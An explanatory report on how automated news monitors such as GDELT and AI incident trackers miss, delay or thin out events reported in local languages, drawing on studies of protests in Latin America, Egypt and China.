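# Language gaps in automated monitoring of world events and AI incidents

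## How automated monitors turn news into alerts, and where language matters

Governments, health agencies and researchers rely on software to follow the world's news. If that software handles some languages worse than others, it can miss an outbreak, a protest or a harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) because of the language in which people first reported it. These systems, called event monitors, collect news or other public reports and turn them into records or alerts. Some follow disease, and others follow protests and wars. A newer kind, the AI incident tracker, is a public database or monitor of AI incidents, which are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, depend mostly on news reports.

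Many events appear first in local-language sources, which publish in a language of the place where the event happens. The language coverage gap is the difference in how completely or quickly a monitor records comparable events reported in different languages. A monitor that records a hurricane in Florida but omits a burst water main in Lima doesn't show a language coverage gap, because the two events differ so much in scale.

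### Measuring a monitor

Recall, which health studies call sensitivity, is the share of real events that a monitor detects. If 50 protests take place in a province in one month and the monitor records 20 of them, its recall is 40%. Precision, which health studies call positive predictive value, is the share of a monitor's alerts that refer to real events. If the same monitor issued 25 alerts to find those 20 protests, its precision is 80%. Real systems can be much less precise. In *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) checked 344,481 protest records from GDELT, a monitor that translates the world's news, and found that only 21% pointed to a true protest once they had removed duplicates and misclassified stories. Many studies combine the two measures into an F1 score, the harmonic mean 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.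 The monitor in the example scores 0.53.

Lead time is how many days an alert comes before a chosen reference report. An alert on 3 March has a lead time of seven days if the reference is a health ministry's announcement on 10 March, and eleven days if it is an international bulletin on 14 March. Lead times are therefore only worth comparing when they use the same reference.

Precision is fairly easy to check, since someone can read the alerts. Measuring recall requires a list of everything that happened, which usually doesn't exist. Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer (2018), in *Selection Bias in News Coverage*, identify this lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to measuring what the news leaves out. Researchers instead use official registers, hand-built lists or a second monitor, all of which are also incomplete.

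Selection bias, a systematic difference between the events a monitor records and all the events that happen, can be a worse problem than low recall. A monitor that misses a third of protests at random still shows fairly accurately where protests happen. If a monitor with the same recall catches every protest in the capital and none in the villages, its records wrongly suggest that protests happen only in the capital.

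### From article to alert

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built the Europe Media Monitor for public authorities. It is a convenient example because its developers explained it in detail. *Observing Trends in Automated Multilingual Media Analysis* (Steinberger, Podavini and colleagues, 2016) reports that in May 2015 the system gathered about 220,000 articles a day, in seventy languages, from roughly 5,000 websites. These numbers are old, but later monitors go through much the same steps, not always in the same order.

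An automated monitor starts with a list of outlets. The Commission's staff chose theirs by hand, aiming for the major newspapers of every country and a similar number of sources per country, with extra weight on Europe. If a story appears only in a district newspaper outside the list, the monitor misses it, and no later step can recover it. If a listed outlet picks the story up a week later, the monitor is a week late. This seriously limits a monitor that reads only English because, as Steinberger and colleagues report, only a minority of smaller events reaches the press outside the country where they happen.

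Picking the busiest outlets doesn't help much. Bourgeois and colleagues tried it on five weeks of GDELT data from autumn 2016, and the 100 most prolific sources produced 0.22 distinct events per article because they kept covering the same stories. When the researchers also favored sources unlike those already chosen, the figure doubled to 0.44.

Monitors also miss some news, or get it late, during collection. Some outlets are behind paywalls, and the software picks up news later from a site it visits once a day than from one it visits every ten minutes.

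Next the software has to identify the language of each article, which is not yet a solved problem for ordinary web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used identification tools on web text in 109 languages, labelled by native speakers. Most of the tools averaged F1 scores in the 60s out of 100, even counting only the languages they cover. On a broader mix of test texts, OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose language model since overtaken by newer ones, came close to the best specialised tool on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but fell far behind on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). An article with the wrong label goes to the wrong translator or keyword list and typically drops out of the monitoring without an error message.

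This problem probably affects news monitors less than those scores suggest. *Language Diversity* (2025) tested three identification systems on 253 news articles in three African languages, including Yoruba and Amharic, and all three systems were right nearly every time. In online forums for the same communities, however, one of the systems, Llama 3.3, classed between 84% and 98% of posts as English, a sign of how freely people mix languages in conversation. So this step is mainly a risk for monitors that also read social media. A monitor with a hand-picked source list can also just store each outlet's language in advance.

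Monitors differ in whether they translate news before analyzing it. According to the GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*, GDELT translates news in 65 languages into English as it arrives, then runs the same English-language software on all of it. The Europe Media Monitor processed each language separately. It offered English translations for fourteen of its seventy languages and extracted details such as the place of an event and the number of victims in only eight. An article in any of the other sixty-two could be correctly filed and searchable without producing a structured event record.

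Evidence on how much translation loses is mixed. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared translating toxic comments into English before classifying them with classifying them directly using a multilingual model. Translating first helped more in languages with plentiful digital resources and where the translations were better, so the languages that most needed help benefited least. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, suggests that translation loses little. Switching from English translations to the original text changed F1 by at most two points out of 100, and when fluent speakers checked 78 translated documents from eight languages, they rated none inadequate. That was a spot check with one rating per document, and it concerned a text's main assertions and stance. A translation can preserve these while garbling the name of a village, which an outbreak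 alert needs.

The software must then decide whether the article reports the kind of event the monitor follows. The older method parses single sentences into an actor, an action and a target. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a sentence in which the US Secretary of State complains about Russian support for Syria's president becomes "US government / disapprove / Russian government". Other systems look for words that define a category, which can lead to errors. Steinberger and colleagues mention that such a system can file an article about a new song under disease outbreaks because the article contains "tuberculosis" and "sick".

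A newer method combines keywords with a language model. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, searched 42 million articles from the first half of 2020 for reports on 470 disasters and terrorist attacks. Their software first kept articles that appeared within seven days of an event's start and contained a word for the place and a word for the type of event. It then gave GPT-3.5-turbo each article's title and first three sentences in the original language and asked, in English, whether the text discussed a recent event of that type in that place. Recall was 95.4% for English, 96.0% for Spanish and 94.1% for French, and precision was slightly higher for Spanish and French than for English. An earlier keyword-only method had a recall of 78.0% on English articles, or 48.4% when it searched only the headlines.

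This is good evidence that classification need not favour English, but all three languages are large and well supplied with software. The annotators also labelled only articles that had passed the keyword filter, so the evaluation didn't count articles missed because their vocabulary wasn't on the keyword list. The researchers had built much of that list by translating English databases. The median event had 13 matching articles in English and none in French, partly because the French collection was a tenth the size of the English one. The quality of French classification therefore made no difference for at least half of the events.

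The next step is clustering, which groups reports of the same event into one record. The Europe Media Monitor did this within each language, usually over a sliding window of four hours, and a separate tool linked the daily clusters across 21 languages. Current methods can group articles in different languages directly by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, trained such a system for 54 languages and measured how closely the arrangement of texts in each language matched the arrangement in English. Portuguese scored 0.839 and Burmese 0.452. Their test articles were machine translations, so part of the Burmese shortfall may come from poor translation. Either way, a Burmese report is less likely to be grouped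 with English reports of the same event. It may remain in a cluster of its own, which looks like a minor story, or become a duplicate record. Time windows can also create duplicates. The OECD monitor groups articles over four days, so an event that is reported in another language a week later can be recorded as a second incident.

The last step ranks the results and sends alerts. MedISys, the public-health branch of the Europe Media Monitor, counts the articles from the past 24 hours for each pair of country and threat, such as Poland and tuberculosis. It divides that count by the pair's two-week average and adjusts for the day of the week. If Poland normally yields two such articles a day and today yields twelve, the ratio is six, and Poland ranks above a country that went from 200 articles to 400. If the software consistently misses half of all Polish articles, it counts six today against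 a usual one, and the ratio is still six because the loss affects both numbers equally. A monitor that ranked stories by their total number of articles would not correct for such losses. Even the ratio fails when the count is zero because the outlet, the language or the name of the disease is missing from the monitor's lists.

### How the losses multiply

For harms from AI, the losses begin well before any article exists. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route from a harm to a public database as a funnel with six filters:

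1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone could detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: a record of it comes into being and survives.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The software process described above falls entirely within the last two of the six filters. A chatbot in the United States that produces a shocking answer, which spreads on social media until the company apologises, easily passes all six. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. The harm is real but spread across many people, no victim can afford to pursue it, and no journalist writes about it.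 The lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

They mainly argue that biases at successive filters "compound multiplicatively". They don't estimate the pass rates, so the size of the effect is unknown, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works. In this example, 100 events reported in a local language and 100 similar events reported in English go through four steps of a monitor.

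| Step (all rates invented) | Local-language events that pass | English-language events that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Source list and collection | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Language identification and translation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Classification | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Clustering and ranking | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All four steps | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Each rate applies only to the events that got through the step before, so multiplying the rates gives an exact result. The monitor ends up with 24 local-language events and 81 English ones. Anyone who took its output at face value would conclude that such events are more than three times as common in the English-speaking places, when the true numbers are equal. Even with perfect translation, a rate of 1.00 at the second step, only 48 local-language events would get through, compared with 81 English ones, because each of the other three steps also loses a slightly larger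 share of local-language events.

The same arithmetic explains why Mengesha and colleagues distrust raw incident counts. Write E for exposure (how much people use AI systems), h for the harm per unit of exposure, and p for the share of harms that passes every filter. The recorded count is then N = E × h × p, and a change in N could come from any of the three. They prefer to compare periods, since a stable p cancels out, much as the steady losses do in the MedISys ratio. In a comparison between languages, p doesn't cancel out because it differs from one language to another. It can also change over time. If a tracker adds Korean newspapers, its count for South Korea will rise even if nothing there has changed. Wang and colleagues raised this problem about GDELT, whose growing list of sources makes a spike in its data hard to interpret.

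### Missed, late or thin

A monitor with a language coverage gap may miss an event altogether, record it late, or record it with less detail. Demarest and Langer (2024), in *Cómo se incorporan (o no) los eventos en los sets de datos*, the Spanish edition of an article on newspaper data about conflict, separate errors of representation, where the sample of events is off, from errors of measurement, where a recorded value differs from the true one. A missing protest is an error of representation, and a wrong death toll is an error of measurement. Early warning also requires a separate check for delay, because a complete and accurate record that arrives after the health ministry's press conference may be of little use to doctors, even if it is useful to historians. Checking for misses requires an independent list of events, checking for delays requires the publication date of the first local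 report, and checking for lost detail requires comparing the record with the original article.

Even a well-measured gap may have little to do with language. Censorship can keep an event out of the local press. Göbel and Steinhardt, in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, found that social media captured 115 times as many protests in three Chinese megacities as English-language international news did, but also 74 times as many as China's domestic news. Wealth and editorial interest may also explain a gap. In the data of Cai and colleagues, coverage of disasters and attacks rose with the number of deaths and with the affected country's economic output, and coverage of attacks also rose with that country's trade with the reporting country. These factors overlap with language, since many of the places that foreign editors overlook are also poor and don't publish in English. To isolate the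 effect of language, a study has to hold the events fixed, or nearly so, and vary only the language of the sources.

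## GDELT: a monitor that translates the world's news

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, collects online news from around the world, translates what it can into English and publishes the results as free data files every 15 minutes. The data scientist Kalev Leetaru created it with the political scientist Philip Schrodt, and its records go back to 1979. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) names The Economist and the European Commission among its users. If language were the main reason monitors miss events, GDELT should miss far fewer than its rivals.

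GDELT has two main products. The event database has one row per event. The Global Knowledge Graph has one row per article, which lists the people, places, organizations and themes in the article and gives its tone. Tone is the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative ones.

### From a sentence to a record

GDELT codes each event as an actor, an action and a target. The possible actions come from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a numbered list of things that political actors do to one another. Protests have codes in the 140s, such as 141 for a demonstration or rally, 143 for a strike or boycott and 145 for a riot. For the sentence "Teachers marched against the education ministry in Lima", an ideal record would have teachers as the actor, 141 as the action, the ministry as the target and Lima as the place. Each record also includes the number of articles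 about the event and a link to one of them, but not their text.

The software recognizes actions by matching words and phrases against dictionaries, which causes many errors even in English. David Lazer, a co-author of the study by Wang and colleagues, says in Singer's *Study*, a university news article, that a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments can be recorded as a political demonstration. The software also reads one sentence at a time, which makes it hard to tell a new event from an old one that a journalist mentions. For instance, a sentence about the anniversary of a famous march may lead it to record a new march.

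### How the translation works

GDELT's translation system, Translingual, dates from February 2015, according to the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*. In its launch announcement, *GDELT Translingual*, the project criticized other monitors for reading mostly Western English-language sources and "missing the vast majority of world events". The project's *Slate French Translates Two GDELT Articles on Language* (2015) mentions magazine columns on terrorism and Ebola in which Leetaru made a similar case.

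The project translated articles into English instead of adapting its software to each language, which would have meant translating its word lists. The Knowledge Graph alone used more than 120,000 words and phrases, its emotion dictionaries had another 1.2 million entries, and the lists grew every few weeks. Many entries are also ambiguous without a sentence around them. With translated articles, a new theme worked in all 65 languages as soon as someone added it in English.

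The main constraint was time, since each batch had to be finished within 15 minutes. The system went through these steps:

1. A fast check separated out the English articles, and a second tool identified the language of the others.
2. Further tools split Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese text into words and simplified the grammar of some other languages.
3. A rough translation used only the most common meanings of each word. A parallel pass improved the grammar as far as time and the resources for that language allowed.
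4. Special dictionaries handled the names of places and well-known people. Without them, the software might translate the Arabic words that make up a king's name literally.
5. The software scored each rough translation by how likely it was to contain usable events.
6. Starting with the highest scores, a slower and better system retranslated articles until the 15 minutes were up.

The better system, an open-source program called Moses, had full translation models for only six languages: Czech, Estonian, French, German, Russian and Spanish. An article in Swahili or Bengali therefore generally kept its rough translation, although Moses could sometimes tidy up the English. Moses could take ten seconds or more to translate a single clause, and a whole batch would have taken over 500 hours on one processor core. Quality also fell when a lot of news arrived at once, which is often when a monitor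 matters most. If the rough translation garbles the verb that describes the event, the article probably gets a low score and loses its chance of a better translation.

Moses produced several candidate translations of each sentence, and GDELT favored those that matched its event vocabulary. The launch announcement gives the example of a German sentence about the Israeli air force attacking targets in Syria. Moses's top-ranked candidate ended with "objectives in Syria attacked", which GDELT's event software couldn't match. GDELT chose the fourth candidate, which had the air force "attacking targets in Syria". This is a sensible way to recover events that clumsy English would hide, but it could also create false ones, since it favors event-like wording whenever a sentence is ambiguous. The announcement gives no error rates that would show how often this happens.

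The place-name dictionary drew on a US government database that records small places under their local names, so the system had a chance of recognizing a remote hilltop in Egypt that only the Egyptian press mentions.

Outsiders can't easily check the rest because the software isn't public. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, built an open-source imitation of the Knowledge Graph software and compared its output with GDELT's. The tone scores differed by 1.79 points on average for English articles and by 2.10 to 2.64 points for translations from French, Spanish, German, Russian and Chinese. But Klimin used a different translation model from GDELT's, so the larger differences for translations mainly show that translated records are harder to reproduce, and those records could still be just as accurate.

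### Which languages GDELT covers now

The 65 original languages made up 98.4% of the non-English news that GDELT monitored at launch. This percentage counts only outlets that GDELT already followed, so a language whose newspapers were all missing from GDELT's list wouldn't have lowered it. The 65 include Chinese, Norwegian and Portuguese twice each, in different written forms or national varieties, and leave out Amharic, Burmese, Hausa, Khmer and Yoruba.

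GDELT now collects news in 152 languages, but its Knowledge Graph processes only the 65 from which the project translates articles as they arrive, according to the GDELT Project's *Global Difference Graph Covers All 152 Monitored Languages*. The GDELT Project's *Truly Multilingual NLP* explains that the limit of about 150 came from the language identification tool, and that the project has built a replacement that recognizes over 400. The wider collection feeds several other datasets. The GDELT Project's *Visual Global Knowledge Graph Expands To Coverage In All 152 Monitored Languages* describes one for news images. *Free Access to World News* (Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli, 2025) describes in detail another that offers short snippets of text around each word of an article, in the original language.

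| GDELT product | Languages | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets of web news | 152 | Stays in the original language |
| Changes to published articles | 152 | Not limited to translated articles |
| News images | 152 | Not limited to translated articles |
| Event database and Knowledge Graph, original system | 65 | Machine translation into English, then analysis |
| Second translation system | 109, counting dialects | Machine translation; other products to move over in stages |
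| Television news | Over 150, counting dialects | Transcription, then translation by Gemini |

GDELT's second translation system is in production, according to the GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0 Now Online*. It emphasizes rare words and place names, and the GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0* lists Burmese among the added languages. GDELT planned to move its other datasets to the system "module by module", and it's unclear whether the event database has moved. In March 2026, Digital Today's *AI translates 25 years of news in 100 countries* still described real-time translation of 65 languages. The GDELT Project's *GDELT 3.0 Coming Soon* promised that existing data files would keep exactly the same format while gaining new outlets and languages. New languages can raise the counts just as new outlets do, but users can check for them in the Knowledge Graph field that records an article's original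 language.

GDELT's translation of television news has advanced faster. Price (2026), in *Great News From GDELT Project*, quotes the project's announcement in January that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, had translated 2.4 million non-English broadcasts for $53,866, or about two cents each. Google Translate would have cost more than $760,000. GDELT now translates every non-English broadcast from the channels it monitors each day, and by the following month the total had reached 3 million, according to the GDELT Project's *Reaching Nearly 3M Global TV News Broadcasts Totaling 6B Seconds*. These announcements concern television, so they don't show that the web event data is translated as well. But they suggest that the cost of computing, which forced GDELT to ration good translation in 2015, is much less of an obstacle now.

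### Fifty more languages, almost the same ranking of countries

Better translation won't necessarily change which parts of the world a monitor covers. In *Two Tales of the World*, Kwak and An (2016) compared GDELT with Event Registry, a news platform that also supplies the OECD's AI incident monitor. They used every article each platform indexed on the first day of each month from March to December 2015. GDELT's articles were in about 64 languages and Event Registry's in 14. English made up 40.6% of GDELT's articles and 51.8% of Event Registry's.

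The GDELT and Event Registry collections were very different. On each of the ten days, GDELT indexed between 2.26 and 6.43 times as many articles as Event Registry. GDELT drew on 63,268 websites and Event Registry on 20,754, with only 13,867 in common. Event Registry lacked 40.3% of even the most active tenth of GDELT's websites.

Kwak and An then ranked countries by how many articles in each collection mentioned them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.867, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding about fifty languages mostly did not move rarely mentioned countries up the list, so missing languages were probably not the main reason those countries got little coverage. Kwak and An suggest that journalists everywhere share a "world hierarchy" of which countries matter. A Bengali newspaper also reports on the United States and Russia, so translating it adds articles about those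 countries along with its local news.

This is good evidence that adding languages doesn't by itself change which countries get the most coverage. But Event Registry was already multilingual. Both collections had the same ten largest languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, which made up about 83% of GDELT's articles, based on Kwak and An's counts. The comparison tests the effect of adding many smaller languages to a collection that already includes the big ones. Going from English alone to ten or fourteen languages might matter more.

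A ranking of countries is also a crude measure for early warning. Suppose GDELT has 400 articles about Bolivia and Event Registry has 100. If GDELT also has four times as many articles about every other country, Bolivia keeps the same rank, even though the extra 300 articles may include the only report of a strike in a small mining town. A monitor could greatly improve its recall of local events without changing the ranking. Kwak and An counted mentions of countries, so their results don't show how many individual events the extra languages added.

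### Checking GDELT against protests

Wang and colleagues tested how accurately GDELT records individual events by comparing its protest counts for Latin America with the Gold Standard Report, a list of protests compiled by hand from local and international newswires. The average correlation was only 0.222. ICEWS, a crisis warning system maintained by the defense company Lockheed Martin, had a similarly low correlation of 0.229. Agreement improved with weekly or monthly counts, and when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014. GDELT was therefore better at detecting national crises than at recording the dates of individual protests.

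Agreement was also closer for countries that appear more often in the Western press, such as Brazil. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reliance on English-language coverage. Brazil's main language is Portuguese, so it has no linguistic advantage over its Spanish-speaking neighbors in a monitor that reads English, but it does get more attention from foreign editors. Such a monitor depends on those editors for almost all its information about Latin America, so lack of language coverage and lack of editorial interest reinforce each other. Reading local newspapers directly would at least reduce that dependence.

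The same study found that only 21% of GDELT's valid protest links led to a true protest. Even among records that had passed filters for keywords, dates and duplicates, software classified only 49.5% as actual protests, and people who checked 1,000 records found roughly the same share. The links date from no later than 2 July 2014, seven months before Translingual, so these results don't measure the quality of GDELT's translations, but they do show that it already had a serious precision problem that translation couldn't have fixed.

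GDELT performed better in other studies. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.80 with a hand-coded list of protests and one of 0.84 with ICEWS for Egypt during a year of mass protest. The hand-coded list came from the New York Times, so the 0.80 correlation measures agreement with an English-language newspaper, which is a much easier test than agreement with a record that includes local newswires from Latin America. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that such results vary partly because press freedom differs. Where a government restricts domestic reporting, GDELT's foreign sources may help.

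### What it takes to make the data usable

Hoffmann and colleagues tested GDELT after it had begun to translate. They wanted a list of the largest protests from 2015 to 2020 in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom, and GDELT gave them 379,747 supposed protest events. Four coders checked a random sample of 1,000, using archived web pages and browser translation where necessary, and could confirm 448. This share is higher than Wang and colleagues' 21%, but it doesn't show that GDELT had improved, because the two figures count different things. A later assessment cited by Klimin put the accuracy of the event database's key fields at about 55% and the share of redundant records at around 20%.

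The researchers first tried, and failed, to train software to remove the false events using only the information in GDELT's records, such as tone and number of articles. They took the failure as a sign that GDELT's errors aren't systematic, which would make comparisons between countries safer. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 1,000 events. The confirmed share also combines all six countries, so it can't show whether records from Romanian articles are worse than those from English ones.

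They then analyzed the articles themselves. GDELT's files contained about 1.36 million links but no text, so they had to download the articles and translate the non-English ones again, this time with free software from the University of Helsinki. For each event, they counted how often words such as "rally" and "strike" appeared in the English versions. With these counts, the classifier reached a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.83 on test data. To apply it more widely, they had to translate over 68,000 articles, about 180 million characters, on rented computers.

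The classifier still accepted 91,721 events, too many to check by hand, so the researchers kept only those with at least eleven articles, which left 6,190. Three coders read these and confirmed 3,564. Some errors were geographical, such as the many Hong Kong protests that GDELT had placed in the United Kingdom.

Requiring eleven articles makes sense for finding a country's largest protests, but it would work poorly for finding early or local events. The filter would exclude a protest that only two Hungarian newspapers covered, however well GDELT translated both articles. Users have good reason to require several reports of each event because GDELT has so many false ones, but this removes many of the small events that translation was supposed to add.

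### Users who drop the languages again

GDELT provides links and codes but no full articles, so anyone who needs more detail has to process the originals, and the software to do that is easiest to find for English. Hoffmann and colleagues paid for a second translation. Others have narrowed the input. iCore, a research tool built on GDELT, was meant to improve quality by limiting its searches to 111 major English-language outlets, although its results later included other sources. Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli wrote a program that rebuilds whole articles from GDELT's snippets, but it doesn't yet handle languages written without spaces, such as Japanese and Chinese, which was the seventh-largest language in Kwak and An's sample of GDELT.

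The clearest case is IDETECT, a tool of the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), a non-governmental organization that tracks people forced to flee their homes who stay within their country. *Developing Annotated Resources for Internal Displacement Monitoring* (Poletto, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. IDETECT selects articles that GDELT has labeled with any of a broad set of themes, such as refugees or evacuation, to avoid missing anything important. It keeps only the links from GDELT, then downloads the articles and uses its own software to extract the cause, place and date of the displacement and the number of people displaced. Experts then review most of the output.

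At the time, however, IDETECT processed only articles originally published in English. If only Portuguese-language newspapers reported a flood evacuation in Mozambique, GDELT could translate the articles and label the evacuation correctly, but IDETECT would still discard them.

Poletto and colleagues wanted to change this, and had experts label 200 articles each in English, French and Spanish as training material. It is unclear whether IDETECT now reads other languages. The Migration Data Portal's *Nowcasting internal migration movements by using an AI-enabled news analyses tool* describes it as reading the world's news and reports from the United Nations and aid groups, but doesn't specify languages. IDMC's *API documentation* mentions combining data in different languages, but this refers to the organization's final database, which also draws on governments and UN agencies. A displacement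 missing from English-language news can therefore still get into IDMC's figures, but if the English filter is still in place, it has to do so through a report from an official body or aid agency, which may come later than the first local article.

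## Protests and disasters that English-language news leaves out

A tool like IDETECT, which discarded everything not first published in English, can find only events that an English-language outlet covered. Researchers have measured how much this excludes by comparing English-language and local records of protests in the same places. The English-language press missed most of the protests, and language is only part of the reason.

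Steinberger and colleagues report that when the Europe Media Monitor's software looked for matching stories in different languages, only some stories had a counterpart, and most were of national interest. Smaller disease outbreaks, ethnic clashes and accidents seldom reached the foreign press, while wars, summits and large disasters usually appeared in English. News about places in Latin America was mostly in Spanish and Portuguese, and little news about Russia or China was in any language but Russian or Chinese. Steinberger and colleagues give no percentages, and some stories may have lacked a counterpart only because the software failed to match them.

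### One protest in nineteen

Herkenrath and Knoll (2011), in *Protest events in international press coverage*, compared national and international newspaper coverage of some 1,800 protests in Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay in 2006. Only 5.3% of the protests reported in the national newspapers also appeared in the international English-language press. A monitor that read only those international newspapers would therefore have found about 5% of the nationally reported protests, even with perfect software. It would have found a still smaller share of all protests, since the national newspapers must have missed some too.

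The rate also differed significantly between the three countries, even after Herkenrath and Knoll controlled for the number of participants, the presence of well-known people and whether the protest turned into a riot. This makes comparisons between countries unreliable. If English-language newspapers report 8% of protests in one country and 2% in another, a count based on them will show four times as many protests in the first country even when the true numbers are equal.

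Language can't easily explain these differences. The national press in all three countries publishes mainly in Spanish, so a language barrier should reduce foreign coverage of each by about the same amount. The barrier may still contribute to the low overall rate, but something else must make foreign editors more interested in one country than in another.

Local news can differ from national news even when both use the same language. *Local protest event analysis* (2024) compared the two in Germany and found similar waves of protest in both, but the national data concentrated on shorter periods of intense activity. Labor and environmental protests were more prominent in the local data, while protests about immigration and gender were more prominent in the national data. Some apparent language gaps in coverage are therefore differences between national and local news.

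Journalists describe many obstacles to coverage that are unrelated to translation. For *Unreported Realities*, Parkinson (2023) interviewed 15 journalists who had worked in the Middle East and Africa. She distinguishes access bias, which depends on whether reporters can safely reach a story, from editorial bias, which depends on whether an editor wants it. Access has become worse in some places. Eighteen US newspapers and two newspaper chains closed their foreign bureaus between 1998 and 2010, and the news agency Agence France-Presse stopped sending journalists to rebel-held parts of Syria. Editorial bias affected a wire-service reporter in sub-Saharan Africa, who attracted many readers only when she mentioned Donald Trump, then president. Her editor told her to work his administration into as many stories as she could.

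### Which protests go missing in Egypt

The protests that English-language sources miss also tend to be of a different kind from those they report. *Which protests count?* (Killian Clarke, 2023; online 2021) examined this by comparing datasets for Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Syria and Tunisia. Datasets that researchers had built from local sources contained considerably more protests than most ready-made international datasets, which relied primarily on English-language sources. Parkinson notes that the size of the difference varied widely.

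Clarke then focused on Egypt from January 2012 to July 2013, when the army removed President Mohamed Morsi. *Popular Mobilization and Egypt's Counterrevolution* (Clarke, 2025) describes what appears to be the same local dataset. It contains about 7,500 protests and similar events over eighteen months, or nearly 14 a day, all from the Arabic-language newspaper Al-Masry Al-Youm.

He compared the local data with two international datasets, ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) and SCAD (the Social Conflict Analysis Database). According to *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), people do most of the coding for both. Any differences therefore can't be due mainly to GDELT's software misclassifying protests.

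Both ACLED and SCAD significantly overcounted large, urban, violent and political protests in Egypt. This presumably means that such protests made up too large a share of the data, not that either dataset invented them. A user would think Egyptian protests were more violent and political than they were, and would see too few of the small, peaceful ones.

Clarke's statistical models of how the authorities repressed protests also gave different results with SCAD than with the local dataset. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose police break up 50 of 100 large protests and 50 of 1,000 small ones, so that a large protest is ten times as likely to be broken up. A foreign newspaper reports all the large protests, but its correspondents mostly hear about small ones when police intervene. It reports 40 of the 50 small protests that police broke up and 40 of the 950 that they left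 alone. Anyone who relied on this newspaper would find that police broke up half of the protests of each size, and would wrongly conclude that size made no difference.

The local dataset also had gaps. Clarke compared it with records compiled by two Egyptian activist groups and found that it undercounted small labor protests outside the capital. Translation can't explain the undercount, since the dataset came from a major Arabic-language newspaper and the workers speak Arabic. A monitor that adds one such newspaper for each country will catch many more events, but its data will also reflect the preferences of that newspaper's editors. Clarke still recommends using local sources whenever possible to study protest within a single country.

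These results may not apply to ACLED's newer data. The project uses more than 1,200 non-English sources in over 100 languages and more than 50 local partner organizations, according to the Wikipedia article *Armed Conflict Location and Event Data*.

### When the local press can't report either

Reading local newspapers helps much less where the government controls them. Göbel and Steinhardt recorded 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016, counting only gatherings of at least ten people. They searched a database of over 1,000 news outlets worldwide, another of over 600 Chinese-language newspapers, and several broadcasters and dissident websites. For social media, they used an archive built by the activists Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, who searched for eyewitness posts, mainly on the microblogging site Sina Weibo, and checked them against other sources.

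| Source | Protests found | Share of all 3,107 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese social media | 2,897 | 93.2% |
| Dissident websites | 279 | 9.0% |
| Chinese-language international news, including Hong Kong and Taiwan | 84 | 2.7% |
| Domestic news | 39 | 1.3% |
| English-language international news | 25 | 0.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some protests appeared in several sources. The domestic news reported only about 1.6 times as many protests as the English-language news. In Herkenrath and Knoll's study of Latin America, the national press reported about 19 times as many as the English-language press. The studies chose their newspapers differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the selection methods are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

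Even perfect translation would have left out nearly all the protests. A monitor that started with the 25 protests in the English-language news and added a perfect translation of every domestic article in the study would have recorded at most 64, or 2% of the total. Adding the Chinese-language international news would have raised that to at most 134, about five times the original number but still only 4% of the total.

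The domestic press had plenty of reporters, so a shortage can't explain why it found so little. China had 258,000 domestic journalists in 2014, while only 636 foreign journalists had registered with its foreign ministry in 2015, not counting those from Hong Kong and Taiwan. The subjects of the missing protests also point to censorship. Domestic news reported none of the 59 protests that challenged the political regime, and only 16 of them (27%) appeared on social media, compared with 93% of protests overall. Censors seem to have been much more tolerant of complaints about officials and the police, since 82% of those appeared on social media.

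Editors in free countries also ignore many small protests, and half of the Chinese protests had about thirty participants or fewer. Göbel and Steinhardt cite studies in which domestic news covered 80% of protests in Swiss cities and 46% in a US state capital, but only 13% in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 7% there in 1991. At the lowest of these rates, Chinese newspapers would have reported about 217 of the protests instead of 39. The comparison is rough because the protests in those studies may have been larger or better organized, but it suggests that ordinary news judgment explains much of the missing coverage and that censorship removed most of what editors would otherwise have reported.

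Language probably had some effect too. Among international outlets, which Chinese censors don't control directly, those publishing in Chinese reported 84 protests and those publishing in English reported 25. But the gap also reflects distance and interest, since Hong Kong newspapers are close to Guangzhou and many of their readers care about events there. Comparing only Chinese-language outlets shows the effect of censorship more clearly. The international ones reported more than twice as many protests as the domestic ones, even though the domestic press had far more journalists in the area.

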